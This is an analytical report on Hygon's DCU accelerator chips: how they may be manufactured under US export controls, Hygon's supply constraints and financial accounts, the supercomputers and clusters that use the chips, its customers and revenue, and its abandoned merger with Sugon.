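Shensuan two was in commercial use by May 2024, well after footnote 4 took effect. Hygon could have used wafers made before October 2022 or moved production to China. Stockpiled wafers are a less convincing explanation for Shensuan three, which entered commercial use only in 2025. A Chinese factory probably made that chip, unless Hygon obtained a licence or a supplier evaded the rules.

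SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, is the strongest candidate to manufacture the DCU. Researchers who took apart a Huawei phone in 2023 found a processor that SMIC had made on a 7 nm-class process, which showed that SMIC could make advanced chips without the newest foreign equipment. This does not show that SMIC makes the DCU, and Hygon has not published the process used for Shensuan three.

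### What the accounts reveal about supply

In its risk section, Hygon warns that some suppliers' products are scarce or proprietary, and that replacing a supplier that left because of the Entity List would be costly. Its five largest suppliers accounted for 53% of its purchases by value in 2025, and the largest accounted for 17%. These figures cover both CPUs and DCUs.

The accounts give some suppliers letters instead of names, but two of the five largest can be partly identified. Purchases from the fourth largest exactly match the 586 million yuan in intellectual-property fees that Hygon paid to "Company G", a minority shareholder in one of its subsidiaries. The two AMD ventures are the only subsidiaries that Hygon does not fully own, and the outside stakes in them are the same size as AMD's were in 2022. Company G is therefore probably AMD, which would mean that Hygon was still paying for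 AMD technology in 2025. The third largest supplier appears to be "Company D", a major shareholder that sells Hygon technical, data-centre and processing services, a description that fits Sugon.

The table shows how much money Hygon had tied up in inventory and advance payments. Figures for March 2026 come from its first-quarter report (海光信息, *2026年第一季度报告*), and a dash marks a figure missing from that report.

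| Million yuan | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total stock | 5,425 | 6,406 | 7,333 |
| Raw materials | 3,236 | 2,284 | – |
| Part-finished products | 866 | 1,680 | – |
| Finished products, including those shipped | 1,323 | 2,443 | – |
| Advance payments to suppliers | 1,240 | 2,885 | 3,440 |
| Long-term payments for factory capacity | 714 | 387 | – |

At the end of 2025, Hygon's inventory was worth slightly more than a year's cost of sales. This would give it time to respond if a supplier stopped deliveries, but only if it held the right parts. A large stock of processors would be little help if memory for the cards ran short. Hygon says it plans production about six months ahead and buys wafers early, so some of the inventory is normal for its business.

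Hygon's advance payments to suppliers more than doubled in 2025, which the company attributes to long purchasing times and strategic stockpiling. One supplier held 1,345 million yuan of this money. Hygon's purchases from its largest supplier that year totalled 1,458 million yuan, so whichever supplier held the advance, it equalled at least 11 months of that supplier's 2025 sales to Hygon. An advance this large suggests that Hygon badly wanted the goods, which could be wafers, memory or something else.

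The fall in payments for factory capacity does not necessarily mean that Hygon had less capacity available. Hygon recovered 207 million yuan of this money in 2025, and the rest of the fall matches an increase in sums due within a year. Hygon therefore appears to have made no new payments of this kind, perhaps because an earlier agreement was running down.

### How much supply still limits output

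Hygon's growth is the best evidence that the constraint has eased. Its revenue rose 57% in 2025, and in the first quarter of 2026 it was 68% higher than a year earlier, so the company either obtained many more chips or sold existing stock. Finished stock rose in 2025, so selling old stock is unlikely to explain that year's growth. However, these revenue figures include CPUs, which could account for most of the increase.

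There are also signs that Hygon buys more from Chinese suppliers. It owed suppliers 1,115 million yuan at the end of 2025, only about 2% of it in foreign currency. Foreign chip factories usually charge in dollars, so the low share is consistent with domestic production, though Hygon could also buy foreign goods through a Chinese intermediary. Sugon (中科曙光, 2025) told investors in December 2025 that it had depended partly on foreign technology when the US listed it in 2019, but had made many breakthroughs since. Its examples were mostly complete computer systems and software, so they are weak evidence about chip factories.

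Hygon's rising costs suggest that supply is still tight. The cost of materials in the products it sold rose by 126% in 2025, more than twice as fast as revenue. The company blamed higher prices for raw materials and memory-related parts, and a shortage of packaging and testing capacity that had raised fees for those services. DIGITIMES Asia's *Hygon steps deeper into China's AI-compute core with rising DCU adoption* reported that material costs had slowed profit growth. Hygon's gross margin was about 56% in the first quarter of 2026, down from 61% a year earlier. Memory prices have risen worldwide, so export controls are not the only possible cause of the higher costs.

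Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, could be another limit. In a simple model with randomly scattered defects:

yield ≈ e^(−chip area × defects per unit area)

If a factory averaged 0.2 defects per square centimetre, about 30% of chips measuring 6 square centimetres would work. Splitting each chip into two halves would raise the yield to about 55%, because one defect would ruin only half as much silicon. Hygon uses designs that join several smaller chips in one package, but these need more packaging capacity, which Hygon says is scarce.

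Hygon says better testing and monitoring have significantly improved yields on several projects, but it gives no percentages. It increased its provision for losses on part-finished products from 14 million to 110 million yuan in 2025. Poor yields, ageing products or lower expected prices could have contributed to the increase.

HBM may be the hardest part to replace. A Chinese factory can make the processor and a Chinese company can package it, but a card designed for HBM cannot ship without it. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has been developing its own HBM, which could eventually remove the dependence on foreign suppliers. Hygon has not said whether it uses CXMT's memory, how much foreign HBM it has in stock, or how many DCUs it could build with that stock.

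## Where DCUs are installed and who uses them

Hygon does not publish the number of DCUs it has sold or a list of the sites that use them. The clearest evidence comes from scientists who describe the supercomputers they ran their programs on.

### ORISE and its early DCUs

Han and colleagues ran their steel simulation on ORISE, which has 28,344 DCUs, four in each node. At about 7 TFLOPS each, the DCUs account for the machine's FP64 peak of 200 petaflops. Each node also has one 32-core Hygon C86 7185 CPU with 128 GB of memory, and a 200 Gb/s network connects the nodes.

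Han and colleagues used all 7,086 nodes, so these DCUs were installed and working. The neural network at the centre of their program ran at 80 petaflops, or about 2.8 TFLOPS per card. They describe this as 40% of the machine's peak, but that peak is for FP64. Their calculation mixed FP32 and FP16, in which the cards are probably faster, so the true share is likely to be lower.

The program ran about 52 times as fast on the whole machine as on 128 nodes, using about 55 times as many nodes. This is a weak test of the network because the researchers divided the steel into blocks that exchange no data during the simulation.

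They also ran the program on three large Chinese machines that don't use DCUs. Tianhe-3 and New Sunway have FP64 peaks of 1,600 and 1,500 petaflops, seven to eight times that of ORISE. Tecorigin has 4,096 accelerators designed by its maker. A large supercomputer built with Chinese chips therefore doesn't necessarily use DCUs.

### The Sugon 8000 and an unnamed machine

The plasma simulation by Fan and colleagues ran on BW1000 cards in the Sugon 8000, also called Dengfeng. The machine's nodes are connected by scaleFabric, a network that supports remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one node read or write another's memory without involving the other node's CPU. Four of the six authors work at the National Supercomputing Center in Zhengzhou, so the machine may well be there, although researchers often use supercomputers remotely. The tests used at most eight cards, so they don't show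 how many are installed.

In *TokaGLINT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used far more accelerators on what they call "China's latest heterogeneous supercomputer". They don't name the machine or the company that made its accelerators, but their description of the accelerators closely matches the BW1000.

| Feature | BW1000 in the Sugon 8000 | Accelerator in the unnamed machine |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 64 GB | 64 GB |
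| Memory bandwidth | 1.8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
| Peak FP64 | 30 TFLOPS | 32.7 TFLOPS |
| Programming | HIP, through DTK | HIP-compatible |
| Network between nodes | scaleFabric, with RDMA | "InfiniBand-like", with RDMA |

The evidence that the unnamed accelerator is a DCU is indirect but fairly strong. Most Chinese AI chips are not designed for fast FP64 arithmetic, and HIP is AMD's interface. The 9% difference in peak speed could come from a faster version of the card or from rounding. The two machines also seem to have different numbers of accelerators per node, eight in the unnamed machine and four in the Sugon 8000.

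The largest test by Yang and colleagues used 10,752 accelerators with a combined FP64 peak of about 352 petaflops. That peak is 1.8 times that of ORISE, with 38% as many cards.

Their program calculates electromagnetic fields in a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion device. At each time step it solves a very large set of linked equations. Each card divides its part of the tokamak into small overlapping blocks, solves them together as large matrix multiplications, and exchanges results with neighbouring cards. The program repeats this until the answers agree, and does other calculations while it waits for sums that involve every card.

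This approach keeps communication manageable. When Yang and colleagues increased the problem size in proportion to the number of cards (weak scaling), efficiency was still 90.1% at 10,000 cards. On a problem of fixed size, 16 times as many cards made the program 8.6 times as fast, an efficiency of 53.9%. In Fan and colleagues' plasma simulation on the Sugon 8000, weak-scaling efficiency was only 35.5% at eight cards. If the two machines have similar networks, much of that loss probably came from the plasma code. The percentages have different baselines, however, because Yang and colleagues measured against 16 cards on two nodes, which already had to use the network, while Fan and colleagues measured against a single card.

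### Supernodes and the Zhengzhou clusters

In large AI machines, fast direct links connect the accelerators inside a node, and a slower network connects the nodes. The unnamed machine's network has four 400 Gb/s links. If that is the number per node, each node's eight cards share 200 GB/s, or 25 GB/s each, which is 1/72 of the rate at which a card reads its own memory. On ORISE, each card's share of the network bandwidth is about 6 GB/s.

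A supernode extends the fast links to many more cards. In its 2025 annual report, Hygon (海光信息) describes supernodes that join hundreds or thousands of processors and says its software now supports them. Supernodes are particularly useful for "mixture of experts" models, which divide their weights into many specialised parts. Each token uses only a few of these parts, but they may be on different cards, so the cards exchange data constantly.

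Sugon introduced the scaleX640 supernode, which holds 640 accelerator cards in one cabinet, in November 2025. The following month it presented a cluster of 16 such supernodes, connected by scaleFabric, with 10,240 cards. Sugon put the cluster's speed at more than 5 EFLOPS, or about 490 TFLOPS per card, but did not specify the number format. In February 2026 it announced that three of these clusters, with about 30,000 cards, had started trial operation in Zhengzhou. The clusters are at a core site of the National Supercomputing Internet, a state-backed network through which users can rent computing capacity. The trial does not show how much of the capacity customers use.

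The cards in Zhengzhou are probably DCUs, given how closely Sugon and Hygon work together, but Sugon says the scaleX640 can take accelerators from several makers. The use of Hygon's CPUs would not prove that the cards are DCUs either, because in September 2025 Hygon opened its HSL connection standard so that other companies' accelerators could work closely with its CPUs. Hygon's business plan includes adapting applications and offering model services at "national core computing nodes", which suggests that it has a role at such sites, but the plan does not give the number of cards.

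| System | Accelerators | Status | Evidence that they are DCUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORISE | 28,344 | In use | Named by Han and colleagues |
| Sugon 8000 | At least 8 | In use | Named by Fan and colleagues |
| Unnamed supercomputer | At least 10,752 | In use | Inferred from the description by Yang and colleagues |
| Sugon clusters in Zhengzhou | About 30,000 | Trial operation from February 2026 | Inferred from Sugon's ties with Hygon |

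Some rows may describe the same hardware, so adding these numbers could count it twice. The unnamed machine, for example, could be part of the Zhengzhou installation, although a job on 10,752 cards would need more than one of the clusters there.

Counting DCUs in other intelligent computing centres is harder. Local governments and companies often announce a centre's planned capacity in EFLOPS before it is built. That figure is evidence of DCU use only if the owner also names the chip and confirms that the equipment is running. Smaller installations, such as the 224-card cluster that trained the JuZhou image generator, can be easier to verify.

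Customers can also rent DCUs. UCloud, a Chinese cloud company, began offering them on its public cloud in August 2026 but did not disclose how many it had.

### The customers Hygon names

Hygon says that by the end of 2025 organisations in more than 20 industries were using DCUs for over 300 purposes. It names the State Taxation Administration and the General Administration of Customs as customers, along with local governments, several state-owned banks, China's three main telecom operators and internet companies.

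Hygon's directors are legally responsible for the accuracy of the annual report, so the company is unlikely to have invented customers as prominent as the tax and customs authorities. The customer list is still weak evidence of scale, because it gives no numbers of cards, sites or contracts. A bank testing one server would count as a customer just as a telecom operator with thousands of cards would. Hygon also says it has adapted 365 major AI models to its hardware, but that figure doesn't show what customers use the DCU for.

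Government policy gives many of these organisations a reason to buy Chinese chips. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the authorities had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. In early 2026, according to Hygon, eight government departments issued a plan that supports the development of advanced training chips and calls for a secure supply of core AI technology by 2027. These policies help Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers as well as Hygon. A state body's decision to buy DCUs therefore does not show that it found them better than NVIDIA's chips.

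### Revenue and market share

Hygon (海光信息) had revenue of 9.1 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, 67% more than a year earlier, according to its unaudited half-year summary. Most of that growth had happened by the end of 2025, as quarterly revenue doubled from 2.4 billion yuan in the first quarter of that year to 4.9 billion in the fourth. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was only 2% higher than the 8.9 billion yuan of the previous half-year. Customers may buy more towards the end of the year, or limited supply may have held back sales.

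Like the annual report, the half-year summary does not separate DCU sales from CPU sales, so these figures cannot show how fast DCU sales are growing.

Hygon's market share is also hard to estimate without a separate figure for DCUs, but its total revenue allows a rough comparison. The company quotes an IDC estimate that China's market for servers with accelerators was worth $16 billion in the first half of 2025. If the second half was similar, the year's total was about $32 billion. Hygon's 2025 revenue was 14.4 billion yuan, or about $2 billion. Even if all of it had come from DCUs, it would have equalled about 6% of what customers spent on these servers. Hygon's share of accelerator sales could be higher, because the price of a server also covers its CPUs, memory and other parts.

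### The customer behind most of the growth

Hygon mainly sells to server makers, so the tax authority or a bank would usually get its DCUs through another company. Hygon's five largest customers accounted for 90% of its sales in 2025, and the largest for 57%. Hygon does not name the largest customer but says it is a related party, meaning it has ownership or management ties to Hygon. The sales to this customer match Hygon's total sales to a group it calls "Company A", including those made through distributors.

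| Direct sales, billion yuan | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A and companies it controls | 3.68 | 8.14 | 4.46 |
| All other customers | 5.48 | 6.24 | 0.75 |
| Total | 9.16 | 14.38 | 5.21 |

Company A, Hygon's largest customer, accounted for about 86% of Hygon's growth in 2025, while sales to everyone else rose by only 14%. Hygon says Company A bought more for a "special project", which it does not describe. At the end of the year, Company A had paid about 2 billion yuan for products that Hygon had yet to deliver, which was over 99% of all such advance payments.

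The timing would fit the large clusters that Sugon announced in late 2025 and early 2026. If the special project was an AI cluster, DCUs may have made up much of the order. But Hygon does not link the project to any site, and Company A could have bought mostly CPUs.

Hygon's own definitions suggest that Company A is not Sugon. Hygon places Company A among companies connected to a major shareholder through the person or body that controls that shareholder. It puts major shareholders themselves in a separate category, which includes the supplier "Company D". Company D is very likely Sugon, because its description fits and Hygon's other shareholders with more than 5% are investment companies, investment partnerships and a staff shareholding scheme. Company A may be another company with ties to the institute that controls Sugon.

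If Company D is Sugon, Hygon lists no direct sales to Sugon in 2025 but bought about 693 million yuan of goods and services from it, up from 117 million the year before. Technical services made up 402 million of the 2025 purchases. Sugon could still obtain Hygon's chips through Company A or another supplier.

### Sugon's stake and the abandoned merger

Sugon owned 649.9 million Hygon shares, or 27.96% of the company, at the end of June 2026. It has been free to sell them since August 2025, when a three-year restriction dating from Hygon's stock-market listing ended, but its holding did not change. The stake was worth about 146 billion yuan at Hygon's share price at the end of 2025.

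Hygon says it has no controlling shareholder, but Sugon has considerable influence through its large stake and its president, Li Jun (历军), who sits on Hygon's board.

The proposed merger would have put the chip designer and the system builder in one company, letting customers buy processors and complete machines from the same group. Hygon suspended trading in its shares on 26 May 2025 while the two sides prepared the deal, and its board approved an outline on 6 June. Besides the share swap, Hygon planned to raise money from up to 35 investors.

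Hygon's board ended the plan on 9 December 2025. The company said that preparations had been slow because the deal was large and involved many parties, that the market had changed considerably since May, and that conditions were not yet right. The two remain separate listed companies.
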